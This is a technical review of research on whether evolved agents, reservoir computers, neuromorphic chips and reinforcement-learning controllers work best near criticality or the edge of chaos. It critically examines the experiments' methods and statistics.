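Khajehabdollahi and colleagues compared the two algorithms on standard optimisation problems with 50 variables. The evolution strategy was much faster on a smooth problem with a single optimum, while the genetic algorithm did better on one with many local optima. A result that appears with both algorithms is therefore unlikely to come from the way one of them searches. However, they are not fully independent tests, because both use the same world and the same kind of controller, and both preserve the best agents.

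For each task and algorithm, the researchers evolved 32 populations for 4,000 generations, with starting values of δ between −1.5 and +1.5. In further runs, they compared populations that started at the peak (β = 1) with others that started deep in the ordered regime (β = 10). One figure caption gives β = 0.1 for the ordered populations, but the text and other figures give 10. Only 10 fits the definition of the ordered regime, because a network at β = 0.1 is nearly random.

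### Where the populations ended up

With the genetic algorithm, the starting point made a large difference.

| Start | Simple task, 12 units | Simple task, 28 units | Hard task, 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the peak (β = 1) | Fitness rises steadily in every run | Slightly higher fitness than with 12 units | Fitness rises steadily, to a lower level |
| Strongly ordered (β = 10) | About half the runs reach the same fitness | Less than half the fitness reached with 12 units | Fitness stays at 2 |

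A fitness of exactly 2 means that the agents never moved and so kept their initial energy for their whole lifetime. In 4,000 generations, no mutation led them out of this state. In a strongly ordered network, the motor units can lock into one pattern, and a mutant that starts to move without eating loses energy and ranks below its motionless relatives. A noisier controller moves and stops at random, so some agents probably eat by accident, and selection can then favor them.

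The ordered populations that did improve did so in sudden jumps separated by long periods without progress, which Khajehabdollahi and colleagues compare to random search. The populations that started at the peak improved gradually from the first generation, as if climbing a smooth hill. This matches Kauffman's prediction that the fitness landscape is easier to climb near the boundary, although in an Ising network the ordered regime has the rugged landscape, not the disordered one.

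Almost every population that learned to forage ended in the ordered regime. With the genetic algorithm, populations that started in a broad range around the peak converged on a δ of about −0.41, so their β was about 2.6 times the value at the peak. Those that started moderately supercritical crossed the peak on the way, and those that started far below −0.41 stayed roughly where they were. The few populations that ended elsewhere had mostly failed at the task.

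The change from −0.55 in 2021 to −0.41 in 2022 may come from how heat capacity was computed rather than from a difference in evolution. Prosi and colleagues started each network in its lowest-energy pattern for this calculation, whereas the later work used annealing, which could give a different estimate.

A value of −0.41 can mean behaviour very different from that at the critical point. For example, an independent unit with a bias is in the wrong state 8% of the time at its heat-capacity peak, but 0.2% of the time when β is 2.6 times higher. If the foraging controllers behave similarly, selection may favour the ordered side simply because it makes their motors more reliable.

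But selection may not be the only cause. With the evolution strategy, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues noticed that populations tended to become subcritical even without selection pressure. The mutation settings could cause this drift, much as they did in the cellular automata. The researchers did not report runs in which agents survived at random, so nobody knows how much of the movement to −0.41 comes from selection.

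### A harder task and a smaller distance

The theory also predicts that harder tasks keep controllers closer to the boundary. To test this, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues started populations at the peak, evolved them on either the simple or the hard task, and averaged δ over the 30 fittest agents in each run. They compared the two sets of averages with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other.

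With both algorithms, populations on the hard task ended closer to the peak than those on the simple task. The p-value was 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the genetic algorithm, from 54 runs, and 4.4 × 10⁻³ for the evolution strategy, from 16 runs. One figure caption seems to attribute the smaller p-value to the ten runs per task plotted there. That is impossible because, even if every hard-task run ranked above every simple-task run, an exact one-sided test could not give a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

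A p-value alone does not measure how large a difference is. With 54 runs per task, a one-sided p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ means that a randomly chosen hard-task population is closer to the peak than a randomly chosen simple-task population about 76% of the time. For the evolution strategy, with 16 runs per task, the figure is about 77%. The effect is therefore about the same size under both algorithms, and the results for the two tasks overlap considerably. Prosi and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction in 75 runs per task, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³.

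This is the clearest support for the theory in the series of experiments, and it agrees with what Villegas and colleagues found in Boolean networks. But two tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule about difficulty. The hard task also requires a different skill, alternating between moving and stopping, and a controller that has to switch its output more often may need weaker couplings regardless of difficulty. Populations on the hard task may also become ordered more slowly and reach the same δ given more time. They stayed closer to the peak throughout the 4,000 generations, which fits either explanation.

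### Longer lives and altered weights

Two populations with the same fitness can still differ in how well they cope with change. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues let agents that had evolved with lifetimes of 2,000 steps live for 50,000. They compared how fast average energy grew over the longer lifetime with how fast it had grown over the original one. A ratio near 1 means that the agents continued to feed as successfully as before, and a ratio near 0 means that they collapsed. (The printed formula has the two rates the other way up, which would give collapsing populations very large values.)

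With the genetic algorithm, all 54 populations that started at the peak reached a high fitness, and all but one had a ratio near 1. Of the 54 that started at β = 10, 19 had a ratio near 0, 28 had a ratio near 1, and the researchers assigned the other seven to neither group. Fitness over the original lifetime did not predict which populations would collapse.

The agents that collapsed had evolved a strategy that worked only for short lives. They accelerated continuously until step 2,000, when their energy peaked. Soon afterwards, moving used more energy than they could gain from food. The successful agents repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and their energy grew steadily.

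With the evolution strategy, 13 of the 16 populations that started at the peak had a ratio near 1, one had a ratio near 0 and two were in between. The three weaker populations were among the most ordered that the evolution strategy produced. Populations that started at β = 10 never became fit enough for a useful comparison.

These results suggest that starting in the strongly ordered regime makes brittle strategies more likely, but 28 populations started there and generalised well, so order alone does not cause the failure. A fixed lifetime also makes this kind of overfitting easier. Similarly, when every cellular automaton test lasted the same number of steps, some evolved rules alternated between all 0s and all 1s and happened to show the right answer at the last step. Mitchell and colleagues avoided this by varying the test length. Varying the foragers' lifetimes might remove much of the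 difference between the two starting points and would be easier than controlling the distance to criticality.

The researchers also tested how well evolved agents tolerated changes to their weights. They changed every weight by a fixed amount f, randomly up or down, measured fitness again, and fitted an exponential curve to its decline. On the simple task, the exponent was −2.26 for populations that had started at the peak and −5.03 for the ordered populations, which had started at β = 10. Fitness therefore halved at an f of about 0.31 for the first group and 0.14 for the second. On the hard task, the exponent was −1.84 for populations that had started at the peak. The ordered populations never learned that task, so a decline in their fitness could not be measured.

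Offspring born during the last 500 generations show the same difference. When strongly ordered agents mutated or mated, their offspring usually had a fitness near 2, which is useless. Offspring in the other populations varied widely in fitness, and some were close to the best. An ordered population can therefore stay fit and yet stop improving, because the program copies its best agents unchanged while nearly all of their altered descendants fail.

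However, a controller can be more sensitive to weight changes without being near a critical point. β multiplies every weight, so the same change f affects a unit's input more when β is high. Expressing f as a multiple of 1/β would show whether the ordered controllers are fragile for any other reason.

### Other evolving populations

Selection has also left networks on the ordered side in *Polyworld*, a much richer simulated ecology whose agents have biologically inspired neural networks. *Evolution of Neural Dynamics in an Ecological Model* describes how these networks start out simple and develop richer dynamics as the agents adapt. They move toward the edge of chaos until the population can sustain itself. The trend then levels off, with the networks still significantly far from the transition on average.

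The foraging agents and the *Polyworld* agents both end up on the ordered side, but most successful foragers became more ordered during evolution, while the *Polyworld* networks became less ordered and then stopped. The boundary is the heat-capacity peak for the foragers and the onset of chaos for *Polyworld*. Neither result fits the idea that selection for survival keeps pushing networks until they are critical. In *Polyworld*, the selection pressure seems to weaken once the agents are good enough to survive.

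*Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reports the opposite result in a model of a competitive game. Each agent chooses between two actions, and its reward depends on how well its choice fits random positive and negative couplings to the other agents. The population is therefore a spin glass, in which a higher total reward means a lower energy. As it evolves, the population settles near the temperature at which a change in one agent's action leads, on average, to one further change. Separate measurements put that temperature at 0.304.

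The reward in this game is the physical energy of a system that has a critical point, so selection can lead directly to criticality. Foraging has no such built-in connection. Each agent in the game is also a single unit rather than a controller with its own network, so the result is better evidence about populations than about the best design for an individual.

The best regime for an individual can depend on its neighbours. Bessone and Plantec gave each of their signalling agents a 64-unit network and varied both the strength of its internal connections and how far the agent could see. Slightly subcritical agents kept the group near-critical over a wider range of viewing distances. Nothing evolved in these simulations, but the foragers also share an environment, so a δ that selection favours in a group of 50 may not be the best one for an agent on its own.

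### Where to start and where to operate

In the foraging experiments, the best regime for starting evolution differed from the best regime for a finished controller. Successful populations ended at a δ of about −0.41 or lower, but starting in the ordered regime was risky. On the hard task, most populations that started with a negative δ stayed at a fitness of 2. With the evolution strategy, such populations did badly on both tasks.

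Khajehabdollahi and colleagues explain the difference by noting that populations became more ordered during evolution but did not become less ordered, even when that would eventually have improved their behaviour. Since the best distance from criticality for a new task is unknown, they recommend starting at the critical point, from which a population can become as ordered as the task requires.

The paper's own results support a weaker recommendation, that a designer who is unsure where the peak is would do better to start with too much randomness than with too little. Moderately supercritical populations reached the same δ and also learned the tasks, after an initial period of random behaviour. Populations could therefore start safely anywhere from about δ = 0 to about δ = +1, where β is a tenth of its value at the peak. The peak lies near the ordered end of this range, which suggests that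 criticality itself is not responsible for the success of evolution, since success should then fall on both sides of the peak.

The evidence about where to operate is less direct, because the final δ shows where evolution stopped, which need not be where controllers perform best. Mutation may have carried the population there, or the offspring of better controllers may have been too fragile to spread. The researchers did not test whether each evolved agent does best at its own δ by changing only β and measuring fitness again. Even that test would favour the β at which the weights had evolved. A fairer test would hold δ at a different fixed value in each population, by adjusting β after every generation, and compare the fitness the populations reach.

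A population that has become more ordered on the simple task, settling at a δ of −0.41, might also be slow to learn the hard task, which favours a δ closer to zero. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues suggest that some sub-populations may need to stay near the critical point to preserve the ability to adapt. The experiments did not measure whether more ordered populations adapt more slowly, but moving evolved populations from one task to the other would test this.

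Some researchers select for criticality directly and add the task afterwards. In *Reservoir Computing with Evolved Critical Neural Cellular Automata*, Pontes-Filho, Nichele and Lepperød (2025) evolved cellular automata whose update rule is a small neural network. The fitness function rewarded a power-law distribution of avalanches, defined as clusters of neighbouring cells in the same state. They needed several attempts to produce an automaton whose avalanches passed a statistical test for power laws. They then kept this automaton fixed and trained only an output layer to read its state, a method called reservoir computing.

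The automaton remembered five bits perfectly after a delay of 200 steps. In recognising handwritten digits, it matched and sometimes exceeded the best elementary cellular automaton. Each cell of an elementary automaton has one binary value, which is updated using only its own value and those of its two nearest neighbours. Each cell of the evolved automaton has five binary values, so its output layer received 15,680 numbers per image, compared with 3,136 for an elementary automaton of the same size over the same four steps. The comparison therefore does not isolate the contribution of criticality. An automaton of the same design that was evolved away from criticality would be a better control.

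Pontes-Filho and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Guichard that uses criticality only as a starting point. The method first trains a neural cellular automaton to increase its correlation length, the distance over which cells influence one another. It then trains the automaton to balance a pole on a moving cart, by reinforcement learning or evolution, and this second stage can move it away from the critical point. The foraging results favour letting a controller leave its heat-capacity peak over holding it there, since nearly every successful population left the peak when it could.

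## Fixed networks tuned across the boundary

Evolution changes a controller's weights and its distance from the boundary at the same time, so the foraging experiments cannot separate the two effects. Reservoir computing, which Pontes-Filho and colleagues used with their automaton, can separate them. It trains only an output layer, which computes weighted sums of the unit states in a fixed network called the reservoir, usually a recurrent network with random connections. A researcher can move the reservoir across the boundary, keep the task the same and train a new output layer at every setting, so no setting has the advantage that an evolved agent's own β would have.

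In a tutorial review of the field, Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, give the usual update rule. With the leak rate written as a, it is

r(t+1) = (1 − a)r(t) + a tanh(A r(t) + W u(t+1)),

where r lists the states of the units, u is the input, A holds the random connections and W the input weights. The leak rate a sets how much of the old state the network replaces at each step.

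The most common way to tune such a network is to rescale A to a chosen spectral radius ρ. If a = 1 and the signals are weak, the trace of an input shrinks roughly as ρᵏ after k steps. After ten steps, about 35% is left at ρ = 0.9 and 0.1% at ρ = 0.5. But memory can also come from the leak. At a = 0.1, a unit without recurrent connections keeps 90% of its state at each step, so about 35% is also left after ten steps. A long memory alone therefore doesn't show that a network's connections are near a critical point.

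The Lyapunov test described earlier shows whether a reservoir is usable. If two copies with the same input but different starting states converge, their state depends only on the recent input, and the output layer can learn to read it. If they stay apart, the state also reflects where the network started, which is useless to the output layer, so there is good reason to expect poor performance on the chaotic side. It is harder to determine whether performance also falls on the stable side.

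### Early evidence for the boundary

Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, answered yes for networks of threshold units, at least for complex computations on a changing input. Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, in *At the Edge of Chaos*, extended the analysis to networks whose positive and negative weights need not balance. Their networks had 500 units, each receiving connections from 5 or 10 others. Each unit added up its inputs and switched to 1 if the sum was at least zero, and to 0 otherwise. They varied the mean and variance of the weights.

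The boundary was calculated from theory. If each unit has K inputs, the boundary lies where flipping one input changes the unit's output with probability 1/K. Each unit also sends signals to an average of K others, so at the boundary one flipped unit flips one other on average.

One task was to report whether three consecutive past inputs contained an odd number of 1s, at increasing delays. The others were 50 random Boolean functions of the last five inputs. A weighted sum of the raw inputs can't solve most of these tasks, so the network has to remember the inputs and combine them nonlinearly. Performance was highest close to the boundary.

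Natschläger and colleagues then let the networks tune themselves. Each unit estimated the probability that flipping one input would change its output. If the probability was above 1/K, the unit reduced all its incoming weights by about 1%, and if it was below, the unit increased them. Networks that started deep in either regime improved at the three-bit task until they matched networks with weights set to the critical values. Like the learning rules of Aguilera and Bedia, this rule ignores the task, but Natschläger and colleagues measured task performance as the networks approached the boundary. The networks started with extreme weight variances of 100 and 0.01, so their improvement shows that the boundary is much better than either extreme, but not that the optimum lies exactly there.

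In *Edge of chaos and prediction of computational performance for neural circuit models*, Legenstein and Maass (2007) tested circuits of 540 more realistic spiking neurons on a three-dimensional grid. They combined ten values for the typical reach of connections with nine for their strength, and drew 20 circuits for each of the 90 combinations. The input was a noisy version of one of 80 spike patterns, each lasting 200 milliseconds, and the output layer had to assign it to one of two classes.

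To locate the boundary, the researchers delayed a single input spike by half a millisecond, kept all other input and noise the same, and measured how far the circuit's states had diverged 1.5 seconds later. The line where the Lyapunov exponent was zero ran through the region of best performance. The size of the disturbance matters in this test. When they compared runs with quite different spike patterns, the states stayed apart at most settings, so the comparison did not reveal the region of best performance.

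Legenstein and Maass still considered the boundary an unsatisfactory guide. It is a line on the map of settings, so knowing where it lies does not reveal how wide the good region around it is or why a circuit performs well. They proposed measuring two more direct properties instead, a circuit's ability to separate different inputs and its ability to generalise to new ones. A circuit needs both, because one that separates everything also separates noisy versions of the same pattern. On this view, the boundary is a good place to look because the two abilities often balance there.

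### Reservoirs that work best away from the edge

Most simulations that supported tuning to the boundary used tanh units. Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, tried units governed by cubic polynomials, which can represent a wider range of physical devices. When such a reservoir loses stability, its values often grow without bound rather than becoming chaotic, so Carroll calls the boundary the edge of stability.

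All the reservoirs had 100 units. In one type, the states changed continuously according to

dr_i/dt = α[p₁r_i + p₂r_i² + p₃r_i³ + Σ A_ij r_j + W_i s(t)],

where s is the input signal. In the other type, the same expression gave the state at the next time step. Carroll varied p₁ in the continuous reservoirs and α in the stepwise ones.

One input signal came from the Lorenz system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. The reservoir received x and had to reproduce z. The other signal came from a chaotic map with three variables, and the reservoir received the first variable and had to reproduce the third. In each case, Carroll trained the output layer on 10,000 points and tested it on a new signal.

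| Reservoir | Signal | Smallest error | Change near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, spectral radius 0.29 | Lorenz | At the edge | Dimension rises very little |
| Continuous, spectral radius 2.79 | Lorenz | Away from the edge | Dimension rises, synchronisation weakens |
| Stepwise, spectral radius 0.5 | Chaotic map | Away from the edge | Reservoir becomes too slow |
| Stepwise, spectral radius 0.5 | Lorenz | At the edge | Reservoir slows, but less harmfully |

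The two continuous reservoirs also differed in p₂, p₃ and α, so the spectral radius alone does not explain their different results.

Carroll attributes the result in the second row to a loss of generalized synchronization, the condition that the reservoir's state is a continuous function of the Lorenz system's state. A reservoir can reproduce z from x only if this condition holds. Near the edge, the influence of the reservoir's past fades slowly, which can break the condition.

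The Kaplan–Yorke dimension estimates the fractal dimension of a chaotic system's states from its Lyapunov exponents. To calculate it, one adds up the exponents from the largest down for as long as the sum stays positive. The dimension is the number of exponents added, plus their sum divided by the absolute value of the next exponent. The Lorenz system has exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.6, so its dimension is about 2 + 0.91/14.6 = 2.06.

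A reservoir adds its own exponents to the list. If its largest exponent is −20, it ranks below −14.6 and does not change the dimension. If it is −5, it ranks above −14.6, and the dimension rises to 2 + 0.91/5 = 2.18. At −2 the dimension is 2.45. The reservoir's states then have a more complicated structure than the Lorenz system's, and similar Lorenz states can produce rather different reservoir states. Carroll measured the likelihood that a continuous function linked the two sets of states, which fell as the error rose. *Dimension of Reservoir Computers* (2019) had already used the rise in dimension to explain why some reservoirs had their smallest training error away from the edge.

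The third row is simpler to explain, because the reservoir synchronised better toward the edge but responded too slowly to follow the fast changes in the signal. A long memory was no help. The map's third variable is just the fractional part of the first variable two steps earlier, so anything the reservoir retains from much earlier interferes. The same reservoir did best at the edge with the smoother Lorenz signal, so the best setting depends on the signal as well as the network.

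Entropy was highest near the edge in all of these simulations, including those in which prediction was worse there. Tuning the reservoir to maximum entropy would therefore sometimes have led to a poor setting. Heat capacity carries the same risk because it too describes the network's statistics without reference to the task.

Carroll searched random parameter combinations for examples of both outcomes. The counterexamples prove that the edge is not always best, but they do not show how often it fails. *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (Carroll, 2019) similarly found that the edge could give the best performance at some parameter values and poor performance at others. This is a practical problem for reservoirs built from physical devices, whose parameters can vary only within a limited range. All the tasks in the 2020 paper involved reproducing a continuous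 signal. Carroll leaves open whether classification needs the same kind of synchronisation, and a controller that chooses between a few discrete actions may be closer to a classifier.

Another reason to keep some distance from the edge is that Carroll's reservoirs became unstable while their average Lyapunov exponent was still negative. The exponent over a single time step can be positive in some states, and if a reservoir enters such a state, its activity may grow without recovering. Tanh and Ising units have bounded outputs, so this danger does not apply to the controllers described earlier.

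Jalan and colleagues accept Carroll's conclusion that the edge is not a universal optimum and that high entropy does not guarantee accurate prediction. In one of their own examples, a reservoir of 300 tanh units with a spectral radius of only 0.18 learned the behaviour of two coupled oscillators from three coupling strengths at which the oscillations persisted. It then predicted that the oscillations would stop when the coupling strength fell to about 3.62, close to the true value of about 3.6. Jalan and colleagues did not compare different spectral radii in this example, so a larger one might have worked as well. But the example contradicts the simple rule, which Stephenson and Macomber repeat in their survey, that computation is best at a spectral radius near 1.

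To make this prediction, the reservoir used its own output as its next input. This feedback changes the effective connections from A to A + WV, where V holds the trained output weights. The combined system lost stability at 3.62, although the random network was far from its own boundary. An agent's controller forms a similar loop with its environment, so even a controller that is very stable on its own can produce oscillating or unstable behaviour.

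### A chip that sets its own distance from criticality

*Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity* (Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the most direct tests of how the best setting depends on the task. The experiments used a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, a neuromorphic chip whose electronic circuits behave like neurons and synapses. The prototype has 32 spiking neurons with 32 synapses each, and a fifth of the synapses are inhibitory. The boundary here is the point where activity becomes self-sustaining, at a branching ratio m of 1.

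The researchers controlled the strength of the recurrent connections indirectly, by choosing what share of each neuron's synapses received outside input and letting the chip adjust all the weights. The chip's learning rule made random changes that strengthened the synapses on average, and it weakened a synapse if the sending neuron fired shortly after the receiving one. More activity produced more of these spike pairs and so more weakening, and the neurons settled at about 20 spikes per second. Biologists call this kind of self-regulation homeostatic plasticity.

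Neurons that receive little outside input can maintain this rate only by exciting one another, so the recurrent connections grow stronger and the network moves toward the critical point. With about a quarter of the synapses receiving outside input, avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent close to the theoretical 1.5. The branching ratio approached 1 but stayed below it. In simulations of larger networks, the largest avalanches grew with network size, as expected near a critical point.

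After the weights had settled, the researchers froze them and trained an output layer on 16 randomly chosen neurons. The input was a random spike train divided into one-millisecond bins. In the n-bit sum task, the output layer had to count the spikes in the last n bins. In the n-bit parity task, it had to decide whether that count was odd or even, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot do.

Networks far from the critical point did best on the 5-bit sum, while being close to it helped on the 25-bit sum. Even with five bits, parity required networks closer to the critical point than the sum did. Still, a network with 80% outside input did better than one with 30% at 5-bit parity, but worse at 15-bit parity. Being near the critical point helped even more with parity when the output layer could read only eight or four neurons instead of 16. It also helped more as difficulty increased in a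 third task, in which the output layer had to reproduce a series calculated from past inputs. These results agree with the theoretical prediction about harder tasks and with the finding that the foragers were closer to the heat-capacity peak on the hard task.

Measurements of memory suggest why. Far from the critical point, a single neuron carried a lot of information about the input, but only for about 20 milliseconds. Near it, the information lasted about 60 milliseconds but was less reliable at any moment. The total over all delays stayed fairly constant, so moving toward criticality spread each neuron's memory of the input over a longer time without increasing it. This helps when a task depends on the last 25 milliseconds of input and hurts when it depends on the last five.

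Information shared between neurons, in contrast, rose sharply toward the critical point. Neurons' memory of one another's activity increased almost a hundredfold. Cramer and colleagues note that Joschka Boedecker's group reported similar increases in information storage and transfer in reservoirs in 2012. These increases are not a reliable measure of usefulness, because in the chip experiment they appeared even where performance on simple tasks fell.

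The main experiments covered only the subcritical side, so they do not show a peak at the boundary followed by a decline. "Difficulty" also covers both the longer memory that a larger n requires and the more complex processing that parity requires. The sum task separates them better because it stays linear as n grows, and its results suggest that much of the effect comes from matching the network's memory to the length of the task.

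The chip could also change regime when the task changed. After a switch from 30% to 80% outside input, the network settled after about 50 weight updates. The opposite change took about 500, or half a second on the chip. An agent that could switch regimes like this would not need the single compromise setting that Hidalgo and colleagues assume in their model.

Later work on the full-size chip makes it harder to infer criticality from a long memory. *Autocorrelations from emergent bistability in homeostatic spiking neural networks on neuromorphic hardware* (Cramer, Kreft and colleagues, 2022) used 512 neurons and a simpler rule, which raised or lowered each neuron's incoming weights to bring its firing rate toward 10 spikes per second. With less outside input, the recurrent connections again grew stronger. Fluctuations in the network's activity then lasted more than 500 milliseconds, although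 a single neuron's memory lasts about 20 milliseconds.

The researchers had expected near-critical fluctuations to cause the long timescale, but they found no power-law avalanches. A histogram of the network's firing rate had two humps because the network jumped between a quiet state and an active one. A model with just these two states reproduced the long timescale. In simulations with 256 to 1,024 neurons, the gap between the humps became more pronounced as the network grew. This resembles the phase coexistence that can give an Ising network a large heat capacity without a continuous transition.

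The two chip studies used different learning rules and network sizes, so the later result does not overturn the evidence of criticality in the smaller network. It shows that the same design principle, less input with homeostatic plasticity, can also produce long timescales in another way. Cramer and colleagues did not test the larger network on tasks. Knowing whether a network is in its quiet or active state would probably not help much with 15-bit parity, so networks with equally long memories may differ greatly in what they can compute.

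### Training the recurrent connections

A reservoir stays where its designer sets it relative to the boundary, but training a network's recurrent connections can move it across. Jalan and colleagues review experiments with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and forget. The researchers trained an LSTM on a task such as judging whether a film review was positive. At different stages of training, they fed it a review, disturbed its state slightly, switched off the input and measured whether the disturbed and undisturbed copies moved apart.

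The networks began in the ordered regime and became chaotic as training increased their weights. Their error on new examples was lowest when they first crossed the boundary. With further training they were mostly chaotic but briefly became ordered several times, and the error often dropped temporarily at these transitions.

This is evidence that good performance and the boundary can coincide in trained networks, but it does not show that the boundary caused the improvement. Growing weights also allow a network to overfit its training examples, so error could be lowest near the boundary because overfitting begins at about the same time. Holding the network at the boundary while training continued would test this. The measurement was also made without input, and a network that is chaotic without input can be stable while it processes a review.

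Networks that begin with irregular activity may need to become more stable before they can learn. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) studies random networks of binary units in which the coupling between two units differs by direction. These networks tend to wander without settling, so the thesis adds a self-coupling that makes each unit favour its current state. Above a critical self-coupling strength, large, dense clusters of stable states appear, but the network's ordinary updates reach them only above a second threshold, which depends on network size.

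The learning rule lets the network settle while it receives an input and the correct answer, then changes each unit's weights to make that state more stable. On a harder version of handwritten digit recognition, accuracy depended strongly on the self-coupling. The thesis used a self-coupling of 0.7 for its results on training images and 0.3 for new images, which suggests that memorising and generalising worked best at different strengths. A few strong positive couplings between units had a similar stabilising effect. The method depends on the network being able to reach stable states, so an irregular network gains from moving toward order even if it does not stop at a boundary.

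Chaos can also be useful if the goal is variety. Jalan and colleagues describe reservoirs that had learned several activity patterns and began to switch between them on their own as researchers gradually raised the spectral radius.

Designers also use the edge of chaos to choose the initial weights of deep networks. If each layer multiplies the size of a signal by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it remains after 100 layers. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The gradients that training sends backward through the layers can shrink or grow in the same way, so the early layers receive corrections that are far too small or far too large. Starting with a factor close to 1 avoids both problems and makes deep networks easier to train. In a simple linear network with N units per layer, this means drawing the weights with a variance of 1/N. This argument concerns only how signals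 and gradients travel before training begins, so it does not imply that the trained network should stay at the boundary.

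## Rewarding agents for seeking unstable but controllable states

Some researchers in reinforcement learning use "edge of chaos" for states that are unstable but controllable, and they reward agents for seeking them. A pendulum balanced upright is in such a state, because the slightest tilt grows but small pushes from a motor can keep it upright. This kind of edge is a property of the agent's body and environment and does not depend on activity inside the controller.

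Aguilera and Bedia also used a double pendulum, but tuned the controller's own activity. The newest controllers trained to seek unstable states are feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. They have no recurrent activity that could die out, sustain itself or become chaotic, so they have no internal edge of chaos to tune.

### Why an upright pendulum scores higher

A frictionless pendulum of length l at an angle θ from upright follows d²θ/dt² = (g/l) sin θ, where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a small tilt δ near the top, this becomes

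d²δ/dt² = κ²δ, with κ = √(g/l).

The solutions combine exp(κt) and exp(−κt), so the Lyapunov exponents are κ and −κ. For a pendulum one metre long, κ is 3.13 per second, and a tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds. Near the bottom, the equation becomes d²δ/dt² = −κ²δ, and a disturbance only swings back and forth. Both exponents are zero there, or negative if there is friction.

Suppose a motor at the top reacts to the tilt by adding −2κ²δ − 2κ dδ/dt to the acceleration. The equation becomes d²δ/dt² = −κ²δ − 2κ dδ/dt, and both exponents are −3.13. The feedback makes disturbances die out, although the position is still unstable without the motor.

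In *Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) turn this contrast into a score, controllable information production (CIP). They first defined it as the entropy rate when the controller plays back a fixed sequence of actions (open loop) minus the rate when it reacts to the current state (closed loop). Each rate is a Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how fast a system generates distinguishable trajectories and, under suitable conditions, equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. The upright pendulum therefore scores 3.13 − 0 = 3.13 nats per second, and the hanging one scores 0. An unstable state that the motors cannot influence also scores 0, because feedback cannot change its entropy rate.

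The revised version uses the open-loop sum alone. The two definitions agree wherever feedback can stabilise every growing disturbance, because the closed-loop sum is then zero. The calculation of the exponents treats the agent's actions as fixed, although the agent still reacts to what happens.

### Empowerment and other rewards for sensitivity

An older score, empowerment, also favours the upright position. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce. An agent with high empowerment can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) notes that an agent can controllably reach more states from the top of a pendulum's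 swing than from the bottom. In the one-metre example, a brief push moves an upright pendulum 2.3 times as far in half a second as it moves a hanging one.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues showed in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) that for weak controls, empowerment depends on this kind of sensitivity. The sensitivity is closely related to the Lyapunov exponents, but it counts only directions in which the motors can push. With a torque of at most one newton metre, their agent swung a pendulum back and forth until it reached the top after 10 to 13 seconds, though it was never told that upright was the goal. It then balanced the pendulum with very small torques. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) had already used empowerment for the same task, also without telling the agent the goal.

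Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin (2024), in *SuPLE*, used the exponents as a reward, summing the positive ones over a fixed number of future steps from each state. They trained controllers that always started from rest, as a real robot would. Controllers trained with this reward solved the double pendulum, but those rewarded for reaching the target, penalised for their distance from it, or rewarded for the largest exponent alone all failed. When training started from random positions, every reward worked, so the advantage lies in helping the agent find the upright position. Nguyen and colleagues explain that ridges of high sensitivity extend far from that position, and the agent can follow them.

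They also mention a possible reason why sensitivity and control are connected. In a linear system, the positive exponents set the minimum rate at which the controller must receive information to keep the system stable. For the one-metre pendulum, this rate is 3.13 nats per second, or about 4.5 bits per second. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* derives a related limit on how much more entropy feedback can remove than open-loop control. The difference can't exceed the information the controller gathers about the system.

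### From a planner to a reward at every step

Shah and Tiomkin maximised CIP with a planner. For the double pendulum, the planner simulated up to 1,024 action sequences of 512 steps in each of ten rounds, scored them, and carried out the first action of the best plan before starting again. This takes a lot of computation. The calculation also runs backward from the end of a trajectory, so it cannot provide a reward as soon as the agent acts, as reinforcement learning requires.

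In October 2026, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, published a version that runs forward. It follows a small cloud of uncertainty around the agent's state. The Jacobian f is the matrix that describes how each part of the next state changes with each part of the current one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the cloud, then at each step

Σ(t+1) = I + f Σ(t) fᵀ.

The term f Σ fᵀ stretches and rotates the cloud, and the identity matrix I adds a fixed amount of noise. In an unstable system Σ soon becomes too large to compute with, so the program stores its inverse, S, which stays between 0 and I. The reward and the update are

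r = ln det(S + fᵀf)

S(t+1) = I − f (S + fᵀf)⁻¹ fᵀ.

When the state is a single number and each step multiplies a disturbance by a, the reward is ln(S + a²). For a = 2, S shrinks toward 0 and the reward settles at ln 4, or 1.39. For a = 0.5, S settles at 0.75 and the reward at ln 1, or 0. Growth therefore earns a lasting reward, while steady shrinkage is not penalized in the long run because the added noise keeps the cloud from vanishing.

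The same example shows why the agent needs S as an input. If a = 0.5 at the first step, when S is 1, the reward is 0.22. If the same step follows a long period of growth, S is almost 0 and the reward is −1.39, because the step undoes some of that growth. So two agents in the same physical state can earn different rewards for the same action. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, and adding S to the state satisfies that assumption.

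The rewards add up to the intended quantity because each one equals the change in ln det Σ over one step, so the intermediate values cancel and leave ln det Σ at the final step T. Shah and colleagues prove that, for steps of length Δt, dividing this by 2TΔt gives the sum of the positive open-loop exponents as T grows. The factor of 2 appears because a covariance grows as the square of a disturbance. For the upright pendulum with steps of 0.01 seconds, the reward settles at 0.063 per step, and 0.063/0.02 matches the 3.13 found above to within rounding.

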